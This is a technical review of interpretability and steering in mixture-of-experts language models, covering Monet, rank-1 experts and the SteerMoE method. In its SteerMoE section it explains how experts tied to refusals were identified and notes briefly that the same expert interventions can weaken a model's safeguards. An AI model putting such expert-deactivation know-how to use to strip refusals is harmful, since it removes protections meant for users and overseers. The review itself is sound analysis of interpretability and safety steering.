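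The router also works in halves. It uses one part of the token's vector to give each first half a weight $g^1_i$, and the other part to give each second half a weight $g^2_j$. The weight of the complete expert is the product $g^1_i g^2_j$. Suppose the router selects first halves 3 and 7 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and second halves 5 and 9 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The layer then runs four experts:

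| | Second half 5 (0.9) | Second half 9 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| First half 3 (0.6) | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| First half 7 (0.4) | 0.36 | 0.04 |

A single routing head can't select experts (3, 5) and (7, 9) without also selecting (3, 9) and (7, 5). Monet loosens this restriction by using several heads, eight in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Each head makes its own selection and the layer adds up the results, so one head could select (3, 5) and another (7, 9).

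Multiplying the weights lets an expert be more specific than either of its halves. If the router favours one half for chemistry and rivers, and another for chemistry and football, the product is large only for chemistry. This way, 1,024 halves might serve many more than 1,024 concepts. But the experts can't specialise independently of each other, because on any one token, 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 weights of a routing head.

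### Training the router to commit itself

Nothing so far forces an expert to be narrow. Park and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. The uniformity loss,

$$L_{\text{unif}} = -\frac{1}{2H \cdot 512}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{512}\log g^1_{hi} + \sum_{j=1}^{512}\log g^2_{hj}\Big),$$

is lowest when the router uses all halves equally, where $H$ is the number of heads. It is a form of load balancing, and so may also hold back specialisation. The ambiguity loss,

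$$L_{\text{amb}} = \frac{1}{2H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[\big(1-\max_i g^1_{hi}\big) + \big(1-\max_j g^2_{hj}\big)\Big],$$

falls when each head puts most of its weight on a single half of each sort. Taken together, the two losses push the router to be decisive about each token while spreading its choices over the text as a whole. Both enter the objective with a factor of 0.001.

In the trained model, the uniformity loss was 6.28, close to its minimum of about 6.24 (the natural logarithm of 512). The ambiguity loss was 0.497, so the highest-weighted half-expert in a head had an average weight of about 0.5. If the two choices in a head are roughly independent, the highest-weighted full expert gets only about a quarter of the head's weight, and the rest goes to other combinations. Monet's routing is therefore much less concentrated than the phrase "one expert per concept" suggests.

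Each of the router's decisions also applies to four successive layers, because Park and colleagues reuse the same routing weights across them to save computation. The 24 layers of the 1.4-billion-parameter model therefore form six groups. "Expert 147,040 in group 5" is four small networks, one in each layer of the group, that always run together but have their own weights. A label such as "chemical compounds" describes when these networks run, and each could be doing something different with the token.

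### What the design costs

To see whether this structure makes the model worse, the researchers trained dense models with the Llama architecture on the same 100 billion tokens. They tested all the models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks without worked examples. The average scores were as follows.

| Parameters (Llama / Monet) | Llama | Monet, horizontal | Monet, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 0.463 | 0.446 | 0.453 |
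| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.478 |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 0.520 | 0.503 | 0.511 |

The vertical version comes within about 0.01 of the dense model at every size. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap at the largest size is 0.017 (0.550 against 0.567). Monet also has slightly more parameters than the dense model, and it lacks the usual computational savings of a mixture of experts because it runs all the halves for every token and then discards most of the results. At the middle size, it takes about 8% more computation than the dense model, which is a small drawback if the experts really are easier to control.

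### Masking school subjects

Park and colleagues tested this control on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that they sorted into 14 subjects. They labelled an expert with a subject if the router gave it at least twice as much weight on that subject as on any other. They then masked all the experts with a given label and tested the model on every subject. The table gives accuracy in per cent and changes in percentage points.

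| Subject masked | Experts masked | Accuracy before | Change in that subject | Average change in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 30,155 | 29.6 | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| Biology | 39,551 | 40.5 | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Business | 24,234 | 47.5 | −4.6 | −0.1 |
| Engineering | 24,183 | 33.8 | −4.1 | −0.1 |
| Health | 62,398 | 38.5 | −3.2 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics | 17,787 | 25.3 | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| Psychology | 17,694 | 39.9 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
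| Economics | 27,001 | 31.3 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| History | 118,407 | 39.3 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Philosophy | 26,863 | 37.9 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Physics | 22,594 | 31.3 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Computer science | 28,766 | 28.3 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Law | 47,179 | 32.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Other | 11,045 | 37.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Masking the experts for one subject lowered the score in that subject by 2.7 points on average, and in the other subjects by 0.2. The target subject's score fell every time, and always by more than the average for the others.

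"Unlearning", the researchers' term for this, is too strong a word for most of these results. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25%. In biology, the model scored 15.5 points above that level before masking and 10.8 points above it afterward, so it kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Masking brought chemistry down to the level of guessing, but the model had started less than five points above that level. In mathematics, the model was already at the level of guessing before masking. Some of the samples are also small. There are only 145 engineering questions, so the 4.1-point drop in that subject amounts to six questions.

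Some side effects were also larger than the averages over the other 13 subjects show. Masking the chemistry experts lowered the biology score by 2.4 points, more than masking the history experts lowered the history score. Masking the biology experts lowered the health score by 1.9 points, but masking the health experts did not lower the biology score. These side effects are not surprising, since the subjects overlap and an expert for proteins, for example, could reasonably be used in more than one.

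Park and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on a sparse-autoencoder baseline, OLMoE and their dense Llama model. None of OLMoE's experts favoured any subject strongly enough to earn a label, so for each subject they removed the experts that were most often the most active. In the dense model, they suppressed neurons that favoured the subject. OLMoE lost an average of 4.9 points in the target subject and 2.2 in the others, while the dense model lost 2.2 and 1.1. In both models, the loss in other subjects was about half the loss in the target subject, compared with about a fifteenth in Monet.

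This is the best evidence that Monet's design makes masking more precise, but the models weren't compared under the same conditions. The researchers used different methods to choose what to remove, and they removed different amounts. They suppressed about 6% of the neurons for each subject in the dense model, but masked about 2.2% of the experts in Monet. OLMoE also started with more knowledge, which left more room for a decline.

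More importantly, Park and colleagues do not report what happens in Monet when they mask equally active experts chosen at random. The small changes in other subjects make it unlikely that masking just any large set of experts would have the same effect. But the masked experts are by definition less active on other subjects, so masking them should do less harm there even if they did nothing specific to their own subject.

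### Masking programming languages

The effects were much larger in CodeMonet, a 1.4-billion-parameter version that the researchers trained on code. They used the same rule to find experts for six programming languages and tested the model on MultiPL-E, a set of short programming problems translated into many languages. The scores are pass@100, the estimated percentage of problems that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

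| Language masked | Experts masked | Score before | Score after | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| PHP | 53,336 | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | 81,945 | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | 48,621 | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| C++ | 64,619 | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |

Masking the experts for Python, PHP or Lua almost eliminated the model's ability to solve problems in that language, even with 100 attempts at each one, and barely affected the other languages. The largest side effect came from masking the Java experts, which lowered the Python score by 5.3 points.

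The number of experts masked does not explain these results. The JavaScript mask removed three times as many experts as the Python mask, yet of all the masks it did the least damage to its own language, and it lowered the Python score by only 0.2 points. This comparison only partly makes up for the missing random control, because the router seldom uses JavaScript experts on Python code.

The masks seem to remove the model's ability to write a language rather than its ability to program. Without its Python experts, the model responded to the beginning of one Python function with a shell script that started a database and a web server. Given a function that should return the length of a string, it wrote a C-style main function that printed the lengths of two strings. It had apparently still picked up the task of measuring a string, but it didn't continue the code in Python. It could also still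 solve the same problems in other languages.

Programming languages are also easier to separate than school subjects because each has distinctive tokens. One of CodeMonet's Python experts responds to the quotation mark and full stop before a call to the string method *format*, and another to the word *from* at the start of an import. Such an expert can be very useful for Python without representing anything more general. Biology and chemistry have fewer distinctive tokens, which may be why masking had a much weaker effect on them.

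### Masking toxicity

For toxic language, Park and colleagues had no set of subjects to compare, so they measured how each expert's routing weight correlated with a toxicity score for the text while the model processed toxic prompts. They then masked every expert whose correlation was above a threshold.

One test used about 1,200 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and an automatic scorer, the Perspective API, rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for toxic prompts. The third column is the average score of each prompt's highest-scoring continuation, and the fourth is the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5.

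| Correlation threshold | Experts masked | Worst continuation | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 0.795 | 92.6% | 0.478 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.767 | 90.9% | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 0.657 | 76.8% | 0.478 |
| 0.05 | 14.4% | 0.552 | 56.4% | 0.467 |

Masking 4.1% of the experts made toxic continuations noticeably rarer without lowering benchmark scores. On ToxiGen, a second set of prompts with a different automatic scorer, masking 5.4% lowered the average toxicity of continuations of hateful prompts from 0.642 to 0.504 and the benchmark average by 0.005. Masking 15% lowered toxicity to 0.430 but also lowered the benchmark average to 0.455, about the same as that of the intact model with 850 million parameters.

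Masking experts works moderately well for making a model less toxic, but we learn much less from it about what the experts stand for, because masking the 1% of experts most closely associated with toxicity did almost nothing. The improvement came from masking thousands more whose correlations with toxicity were weak, between 0.05 and 0.2. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation in an expert's weight.

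Even experts with the strongest correlations with toxicity can also respond to harmless text. Park and colleagues show four of the experts they identified as toxic, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.35. One responds to the word "damn", including in phrases such as "damn good". Another responds to "diseases", "cancers" and "infections", mostly in texts about health products. Its correlation is 0.34, so every mask in the table includes it. Masking such an expert may make some toxic text milder, but the expert clearly serves other purposes too.

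The benchmarks might not reveal the harm, because they use multiple-choice questions and do not measure whether the model still writes well. A model that writes vaguer or less coherent text could also receive lower toxicity scores. Masking 14% of the experts at random would show how much of the improvement comes from general damage, but the published results do not include this test.

### How many of the experts are monosemantic?

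All these experiments mask thousands of experts together. They show that Monet's router separates some kinds of text well enough for a group of experts to be worth removing, but they do not establish whether any one expert stands for a single concept.

Monet's results are compatible with every masked expert having a second subject. Suppose two thirds of each biology expert's contribution were to biology and one third to another subject, with the second subjects spread across 13 fields. All of these experts would pass the labelling rule. If the damage from masking is proportional to the contribution lost, masking the whole group would harm biology 26 times as much as the average other subject. In the real experiment, the ratio was only 11.

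An expert could also handle several unrelated concepts within the same subject. A school subject is far broader than a concept, so an expert for both tree roots and blood cells would still count as a biology expert. The lack of overlap between groups isn't evidence for single-concept experts either, because the labelling rule guarantees it. An expert can't favour each of two subjects at least twice as much as the other.

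We would need to know what share of the experts are monosemantic, but Park and colleagues do not report it. The closest figure we can get from adding up their groups is the share with a subject label. That is about 498,000 of some 1.57 million experts in the six routing groups, or roughly 32%. The other two thirds were not tied strongly enough to any one subject to get a label. The 32% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of monosemantic experts, since some unlabelled experts, for example, may stand for a concept that cuts across subjects, such as a grammatical construction.

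The evidence on single experts consists of examples, some of them impressive. One expert responds to the names of US states, in full or abbreviated, and another to chemical formulas. Two experts respond to the token "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian", so neither is simply detecting the token.

Others look much less like concepts. In an appendix, Park and colleagues list some of the experts that received subject labels, with the tokens on which each is most active:

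- A *biology* expert responds to "tort" in "tortoise", but also in "tortilla" and "tortured", to "ut" in "suturing" and to "cout" in "couture".
- An *economics* expert responds to the first letters of "Obama" and "Obamacare", and to those of "insider trading", "Inspector Morse" and "insulate".
- A *mathematics* expert responds to "mill" in "half-million" and "milligrams", "cent" in "centimeters" and "graph" in "graphic".

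These experts seem to respond to fragments of words. The expert labelled biology may well help the model with tortoises, so masking it could lower the biology score slightly even though it isn't an expert on biology. Another expert with that label in the same list is for plants and animals, and it fits the label well. Without a random sample, we can't tell which kind is typical.

Park and colleagues also used Monet to describe its own experts. They averaged the representations of the tokens that activate an expert, inserted the result into a question about the meaning of a word, and let the model complete the answer. For an expert that responds to "cartilage", the model produced descriptions such as a tough, fibrous and elastic substance, but also a thin, transparent membrane. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated these descriptions quantitatively and that their rules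 for choosing experts are basic.

### Why a single expert is hard to mask

The natural next step would be to draw experts at random, label each one, and mask them one at a time, but this is awkward in Monet because its experts share their halves. Setting the weight of first half 3 to zero removes all 512 experts that contain it. Switching off second half 5 as well, to remove expert (3, 5), would remove 1,023 experts in total.

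To mask only expert (3, 5), we have to intervene on the product of the two weights. Monet normally never computes these products. In the horizontal version, it rearranges the sum over all experts (leaving out the constants $b^2_j$) as

$$\sum_{j=1}^{512} V_j \sum_{h=1}^{H} g^2_{hj} \sum_{i=1}^{512} g^1_{hi}\,\sigma(U_i x + b^1_i),$$

so that it can combine all the first halves before it turns to the second ones. This is what makes so many experts affordable, but there is no point in the calculation at which expert (3, 5) appears separately. For a single expert there is a way round this, which is to compute its contribution separately and subtract it from the layer's output. For a mask with tens of thousands of arbitrary pairs, the straightforward method is to expand all the products, apply the mask and then add everything up. Each routing head then needs 262,144 weights per token instead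 of 1,024. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, that is over 500 million numbers per head.

Strengthening an expert is harder still. If we raise the weight of first half 3 to favour expert (3, 5), we also favour every other active expert that contains this half. Changing the parameters inside a half affects all 512 experts that use it. This matters because steering often means adding a concept rather than removing one. Park and colleagues tested only removal.

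A possible solution is to use top-1 routing within each head, so that the head selects one first half and one second half and runs exactly one expert. We could then steer the model by replacing that expert with another, and no unwanted combinations would appear. The model could still use several concepts per token because it would have several heads. With eight heads, up to eight experts could contribute, and we could replace one without changing the weights of the other seven.

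The change would have to happen during training, because the existing models rely on blends. If the softmax covers only the selected half, that half's weight is always 1, and the router gets no gradient from the language-modelling loss. Taking the softmax over all 512 halves before selecting one avoids this, but the weight then varies from token to token.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a router can be more decisive without making the model much worse. When Park and colleagues increased the weight of their two extra losses fivefold, the ambiguity loss fell from 0.497 to 0.260, so the favourite half in a head had an average weight of 0.74 instead of 0.50. The benchmark average with five worked examples fell only from 0.510 to 0.502. A weight of 0.74 is still some way short of 1, which would be a single choice. The researchers did not repeat the masking experiments on this model, so we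 don't know whether its experts were narrower.

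## What happens when each expert reads and writes only one direction?

Monet's experts are hard to mask or strengthen individually because they share their halves. An alternative is to give each expert its own weights and shrink it to a single neuron, the smallest possible size. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) introduced layers that choose from over a million such experts, mainly to save computation. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained much smaller models of this kind, with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. They used these models for the blocking and rewriting experiments described earlier, and claim that each expert is "monosemantic by construction".

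### One neuron per expert

Each expert has one direction that it reads, $d_i$, and one that it writes, $u_i$. Its output is

$$E_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(d_i \cdot x)\,u_i.$$

The product $d_i \cdot x$ measures how far the token's vector points along $d_i$. SiLU, another name for Swish, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values between −0.28 and 0. If the product is 3, the expert's output is 2.86 times $u_i$, and if it is −1, the output is −0.27 times $u_i$. The output is a multiple of $u_i$ for every token, so Ternovtsii and Bilak call this a rank-1 expert.

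Their router works with positions. It compresses the token's vector to 64 numbers and scales the result to length 1, which gives a position $q$. Each expert has a learned centre $c_i$ in the same space, also of length 1, and its score is

$$s_i = 30\, q \cdot c_i.$$

Because both vectors have length 1, $q \cdot c_i$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The factor of 30 makes the softmax sensitive to small differences, so an expert with a cosine of 0.5 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.4. The router keeps the 12 experts with the highest scores and rescales their weights to sum to one. In another version, it selects four experts, adds their output, recalculates the token's position and repeats this twice.

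Ternovtsii and Bilak compared several feed-forward layers in otherwise similar models. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Feed-forward layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Dense, 1,120 neurons (same total parameters) | 29.36 |
| 12 of 1,024 experts, ordinary linear router | 32.76 |
| 12 of 1,024 experts, cosine router | 33.93 |
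| Dense, 12 neurons | 34.49 |
| 12 of 1,024 experts, centres frozen at random | 35.03 |
| Experts assigned by a fixed rule, without learning | 36.04 |
| 1 of 1,024 experts, cosine router | 36.14 |

The dense model with the same number of parameters does best, but it uses about 93 times as many neurons per token. Choosing 12 neurons from 1,024 for each token is only slightly better than using the same 12 for every token. Zeroing all the experts raises the perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5, so they matter a great deal as a group, but the small gain from choosing among them suggests that they do not store much specialised knowledge. A model also predicts text nearly as well when its router has learned nothing, so training puts only weak pressure on the router to sort tokens by meaning.

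### How a rank-1 expert compares with an SAE feature

Apart from the router, a rank-1 expert has the same form as an SAE feature. Both take the dot product of the incoming vector with a fixed input direction, apply a nonlinear function, and write a multiple of a fixed output direction.

An expert has an advantage over an SAE feature because it is part of the model, and the model adds exactly what the expert writes. An SAE only approximates the model's activations, so a feature may reflect how the SAE was fitted more than what the model computes.

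An SAE feature helps reconstruct the vector it reads, whereas an expert computes something new from it. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the read and write directions of all 8,192 experts and found an average cosine of 0.157. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in 62% of experts and nearly the same in none. This makes a rank-1 expert less like an SAE feature and more like a feature of a transcoder, a sparse network that researchers train to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input.

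Experts are at a disadvantage to SAE features because there are fewer of them. SAEs usually have many more features than the vector has dimensions, so that concepts need not share a feature. These models have 1,024 experts per layer and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, and adding experts would mean changing the model itself.

A rank-1 expert has the same form as an ordinary neuron. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) points out that any mixture-of-experts layer can be rewritten as one wide, sparse feed-forward block containing the neurons of all the experts. If the experts are rank-1, each contributes one neuron, which the router switches on or off. Neurons in a dense model also read one direction and write one direction, yet most are polysemantic.

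In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) directly test how much the form matters. They trained five-layer models on short children's stories, some with ordinary feed-forward blocks and some in which only the most active neurons in each layer could contribute. For each of 100 neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the passages where the neuron was most active. It then used only this description to decide which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

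Ordinary neurons scored between 0.565 and 0.667, depending on the width of the block. Neurons scored 0.866 in a model that had 8,192 per layer and kept only the top eight. An ordinary block of the same width scored 0.667, so the improvement came from sparsity, and reading and writing one direction was not enough to produce it.

Rank-1 experts are also sparse, so they probably get some of this benefit. But Korznikov and colleagues keep the neurons that respond most strongly, while Ternovtsii and Bilak's router chooses experts before any of them has computed its response, so it can choose one whose neuron is barely active.

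### "Monosemantic by construction"

To label their experts, Ternovtsii and Bilak used the logit lens, which treats an internal vector as if it were the model's final one. They multiplied each write direction by the output matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary:

$$\ell_i = W_U u_i.$$

The expert promotes the highest-scoring words most directly. An expert with many neurons would need a new list for every input, because its neurons combine in different proportions. The phrase "by construction" is fair in the sense that a rank-1 expert has just one list, which its activation scales up or down (or reverses, when slightly negative).

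A single write direction does not guarantee that an expert stands for a single concept. Ternovtsii and Bilak classify only 15% of the experts as clear specialists, in subjects such as time, places, numbers, emotions and finance, and describe 65% as moderately polysemantic. When they grouped the experts automatically, 73.5% did not fit into any group.

An expert that writes only one direction can still promote several concepts, because that direction can be a mixture. Suppose the directions for rivers and weekdays are perpendicular, and an expert writes along the direction halfway between them. Each unit it writes adds about 0.71 along both, so the expert promotes "Danube" and "Tuesday" together. Superposition predicts this kind of sharing when there are more concepts than experts.

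Even a list of closely related words may be misleading, because it describes what the expert writes but not when. The product $d_i \cdot x$ is a single number, and unrelated tokens can produce the same value. An expert that promotes the names of months might be active in dates, in lists of festivals and after the word "last". Later layers also read the expert's output together with everything else in the residual stream, so the same output can have different effects in different sentences.

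A concept can also be spread over many experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak found separate groups of experts for the integers from 1 to 9, those from 11 to 18, those from 20 to 30, ordinal words such as "third", and ordinal suffixes. The group for 1 to 9 alone has 36 experts, so masking one of them is very unlikely to remove numbers from the model.

If the experts stood for natural concepts, we would expect retraining from a different random start to produce similar ones. Ternovtsii and Bilak matched each expert in one model with the expert in a second model whose top 20 words overlapped most with its own. The average overlap, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists, was 0.15, so an expert and its closest counterpart share around five words out of 20. This is about six times the chance level. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 words, the best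 match among 1,024 random lists would usually share one word, an overlap of about 0.026. Ternovtsii and Bilak report a ratio of about 500 because they compare their best matches out of 1,024 with a single random pair of lists.

The cosine router does not seem to make experts more coherent than an ordinary one. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2025), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, had three language models rate nearly all the 256-neuron experts in two earlier networks, one with each kind of router. Each language model received an expert's ten most characteristic tokens, with no indication of which network the expert came from, and rated their coherence from 1 to 10. The average difference between the networks was less than 0.2 points for all three language models.

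The judges classed 44–54% of the experts as syntactic (handling punctuation, word endings or function words), only 18–37% as experts on a topic, and the rest as mixed. So a coherent expert often handles commas or suffixes, which makes it of little use for steering a model away from a subject.

### What the interventions changed

Ternovtsii and Bilak tested some of their labels by intervening on the experts. The changes in the table are relative to the original probability, except in the first row.

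| Intervention | Probability measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero one expert | "brain" after a medical prompt | 15.6% to 3.9% |
| Block the time expert | time words | −33.7% |
| Block the place expert | place words | −23.2% |
| Block the number expert | number words | about 0 |
| Block the linking-word expert | linking words | about 0 |
| Rewrite a place expert's output direction | place words | −45.8% |
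| Steer towards the time expert's centre | time words, median of 44 prompts | +321% |

The first result is large, since a fourfold drop in probability raises the loss on that word by 1.39. But it comes from one prompt, so we don't know how often the expert matters this much.

The blocking results support the labels for time and place but leave the other two untested. The random control is weak because a random expert would rarely have been active.

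Rewriting did about twice as much damage to place words as blocking did, possibly because a rewritten expert not only stops promoting place words but also promotes other words, which take probability away from them. The larger effect is therefore not necessarily a better measure of what the original expert contributed.

The steering result looks the most impressive. It made time words 4.2 times as likely, an increase of 321%, which would take a probability of 1% to 4.2%. Ternovtsii and Bilak steered the model by moving the token's position towards the time expert's centre. This changes the token's angle to all 1,024 centres, so it also favours other experts near the target. These neighbours may not matter much here, because blocking 99 of them along with the time expert had no more effect than blocking the time expert alone. Steering had less effect on other categories, raising the probability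 of small integers by 84% and of military or legal words by only about 20%.

An ordinary linear router allows similar control. When Ternovtsii and Bilak added a bias to the score of a place expert in a model with a linear router, place words became 293% more likely. In the same comparison, steering towards time words with the cosine router made them 107% more likely. Because the categories differ, we can't tell from these figures which router is easier to steer.

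Ternovtsii and Bilak see cosine routing as an advantage because it lets researchers find an expert from its centre, without running prompts through the model to see which experts respond. But a rank-1 expert behind a linear router also has a write direction, which researchers can read just as easily with the logit lens, so most of the transparency seems to come from the experts rather than the router.

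When steering targeted two experts at once, the effects nearly added up if the experts were in different layers, but not if they were in the same layer. The likely reason is that a token has only one position in each layer. If two experts' centres are perpendicular, a position halfway between them has a cosine of only 0.71 with each, and other experts may be closer to that position than either target. Even if both targets are selected, they have to share a total weight of one. Promoting two concepts at once should therefore work better with experts in separate layers.

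All of these results come from models with 76 to 84 million parameters, less than an eightieth the size of OLMoE. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained them for about 14 passes over WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models perform close to chance on standard benchmarks, so we can't learn much from them about experts for more complex abilities. The tests also favour the experts that are easiest to recognise. Ternovtsii and Bilak identified eight of their ten categories by hand and then intervened on those, which reveals little about the polysemantic majority.

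### Meanings hidden in combinations

Even if every expert had a clear label, the labels might not explain everything the experts do together. This objection was raised in the discussion of *Interpretable by Construction*, a 2026 status report on the forum LessWrong about an attempt to build experts that resemble SAE features. The model groups rank-1 experts into pools, and the router chooses both pools and experts. The pools came to specialise in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations without any labels in training. The report does not claim the same for individual experts, and says that monosemanticity at that level is still a goal. So far the project has trained models with fewer than a billion parameters, each for less than a day.

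A reader objected that a model trained to predict text can move superposition out of the individual experts and into their combinations. Two experts could carry three meanings:

| Activation of expert 1 | Activation of expert 2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | dog |
| 0 | 10 | cat |
| 10 | 10 | bird |

Later layers could easily use such a code. A neuron that adds the two activations, subtracts 15 and ignores negative results would be active only for birds. If birds are rare, a researcher who looks at the inputs that activate expert 1 most strongly will see mostly dogs and label it a dog expert. Masking expert 1 would make the model worse at dogs, as expected, but would also make it mistake birds for cats.

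Since his model can use up to 12 experts per layer for each token, the project's author accepted that there was room for this. He proposed to take pairs of experts that often fire together and compare their joint activity with their separate activity. If the experts are monosemantic, he expects the joint distribution to be close to the product of the separate ones. In the simplest case, where each expert is either on or off, this means

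$$P(\text{both on}) \approx P(\text{1 on}) \times P(\text{2 on}).$$

This test can go wrong in both directions. An expert for hospitals and one for nurses will fire together far more often than the product of their individual rates predicts, because texts about hospitals mention nurses. The test can also miss a third meaning that two experts share. Say 9% of tokens are about dogs, 9% about cats and 1% about birds, and one expert fires for dogs and birds while the other fires for cats and birds. Each expert is then on for 10% of tokens, and both are on for 1%, which is exactly the product, so the pair passes. A measure such as the one in *MetaSAEs* (2026), which corrects the rate at which two SAE features fire together for how often each one fires, would also miss this shared meaning.

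Comparing what the tokens are about would be more informative. For a pair of experts, researchers could label each one using only the tokens on which it fires without the other, then check whether the two labels together describe the tokens on which both fire. The labels "dog" and "cat" would fail this test if both experts fired on text about birds. The labels "hospital" and "nurse" would do well if both fired on text about hospital nurses. A layer with 1,024 experts has about 524,000 pairs, which is feasible to test. But it has 178 million possible groups of three, and with 12 experts active at once, a meaning could depend on an even larger group.

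The reader also suggested training the experts to match a fixed target, such as the outputs of a larger model, to reduce the benefit of encoding extra meanings in combinations of experts. A more drastic solution is to allow only one expert per layer, which rules out combinations within a layer but still lets the model combine experts from different layers. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's models, going from 12 experts to one raised the perplexity from 33.93 to 36.14, an increase in loss of about 0.06.

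## Can masking steer ordinary mixture-of-experts models?

Most widely used mixture-of-experts models have between 8 and 256 large experts per layer, and their developers did not design them for masking. If masking could steer these models too, nobody would need a special architecture to steer a model this way. Researchers have mostly tried to steer broad behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests or replying in French, and have intervened on from five to several hundred experts at once.

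### SteerMoE: finding experts with paired inputs

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, introduced a method called SteerMoE, which compares pairs of inputs that differ in one behaviour. One of the behaviours was faithfulness, which here means answering from a supplied document and not from memory. The researchers took questions about Wikipedia passages and gave the model each question twice, once after the passage and once alone. They then counted how often the router selected each expert on the tokens of the question, which were the same in both versions. If the router selects expert $i$ on $A^{(1)}_i$ of $N^{(1)}$ tokens with the passage and on $A^{(2)}_i$ of $N^{(2)}$ tokens without it, the expert's score is

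$$\Delta_i = \frac{A^{(1)}_i}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A^{(2)}_i}{N^{(2)}}.$$

An expert scores 0.10 if it runs on 40% of the question tokens when the passage is present and on 30% when it is missing. To make the model more faithful, SteerMoE forces the highest-scoring experts on, forces the lowest-scoring ones off, or does both.

SteerMoE forces experts on or off by changing the router's scores. It first takes the logarithm of their softmax to put them on a common scale. It then sets the score of an expert that should run to about 0.01 above the highest in the layer, and the score of an expert that should not run to about 0.01 below the lowest. The layer then selects its top k experts as usual.

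In the four-expert layer used earlier, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k = 2, forcing expert 1 off has the same effect as masking it before selection. Forcing expert 3 on replaces expert 2 with expert 3, which gets a weight of 0.503 to expert 1's 0.497. This reduces the output along the concept direction from 3.19 to 1.49. Fayyaz and colleagues call this soft steering because the other selected expert still contributes. Even so, an expert that the router ranked third now has about half the weight, and SteerMoE applies the change to every token.

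The number of experts they changed differs greatly between models and behaviours.

| Model | Experts in total | For faithfulness: on / off | For safety: on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,608 | 5 / 100 | 5 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 768 | 10 / 50 | 5 / 0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 10 / 100 | 20 / 0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 0 / 50 | 5 / 0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 512 | 10 / 75 | 5 / 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 0 / 500 | 15 / 0 |

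Over 11 benchmarks and these six models, steering improved faithfulness by up to 27% and safety by up to 20%, though most gains were smaller. Some faithfulness tests used passages with deliberately false statements. Given a document with the false statement that Google developed the iPod, Qwen3 answered "Apple" before steering and "Google" after. A model that is faithful in this sense follows its documents even when they are wrong, which is what the user wants if the documents are more reliable than the model's memory.

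The researchers also tested whether the intervention harmed the models in other ways. Scores on MCTest, a multiple-choice reading test, changed little. The models still answered all 100 harmless requests that contained suspicious-sounding verbs, such as one about how to "capture" precious moments, and another language model rated their writing about as fluent as before. The same kind of intervention can also weaken a model's safeguards.

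Fayyaz and colleagues argue that forcing experts off is gentler than forcing them on. A model uses only a small share of its experts on each token, so an expert that is forced on takes one of the few places, whereas a model that loses an expert can usually use a similar one instead. In Qwen3, forcing experts on damaged fluency much sooner than forcing them off did. Yet all the safety gains in the table came from only forcing experts on. A handful of experts was enough in most models, perhaps because forcing them on is as blunt as the researchers warn.

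### What the pairs pick out

To interpret these experts, we need to know what differed within the pairs. In each safety pair, a harmful request was followed by a refusal in one version and a harmful answer in the other, and the researchers counted expert selections on the reply. The refusals all came from a list of 12 stock sentences, mostly variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." The harmful answers were ordinary prose on many subjects. The two sets therefore differed in vocabulary, length, tone and grammatical person as well as in safety.

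In Qwen3, the single token "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most strongly associated with safe replies. Fayyaz and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts are interpretable, but many of them may just be experts for the opening words of an apology. Forcing them on would make a refusal more likely even if none of them were involved in recognising harm, because a model that has begun with "I'm sorry" tends to go on to refuse. Using pairs in which both replies begin with the same words would help to separate the two readings.

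The faithfulness pairs are better because they compare identical tokens. But the version with a passage is much longer, and the question comes later in it. A third condition with an irrelevant passage of the same length would have been useful, because an expert for faithfulness should respond more when the passage contains the answer.

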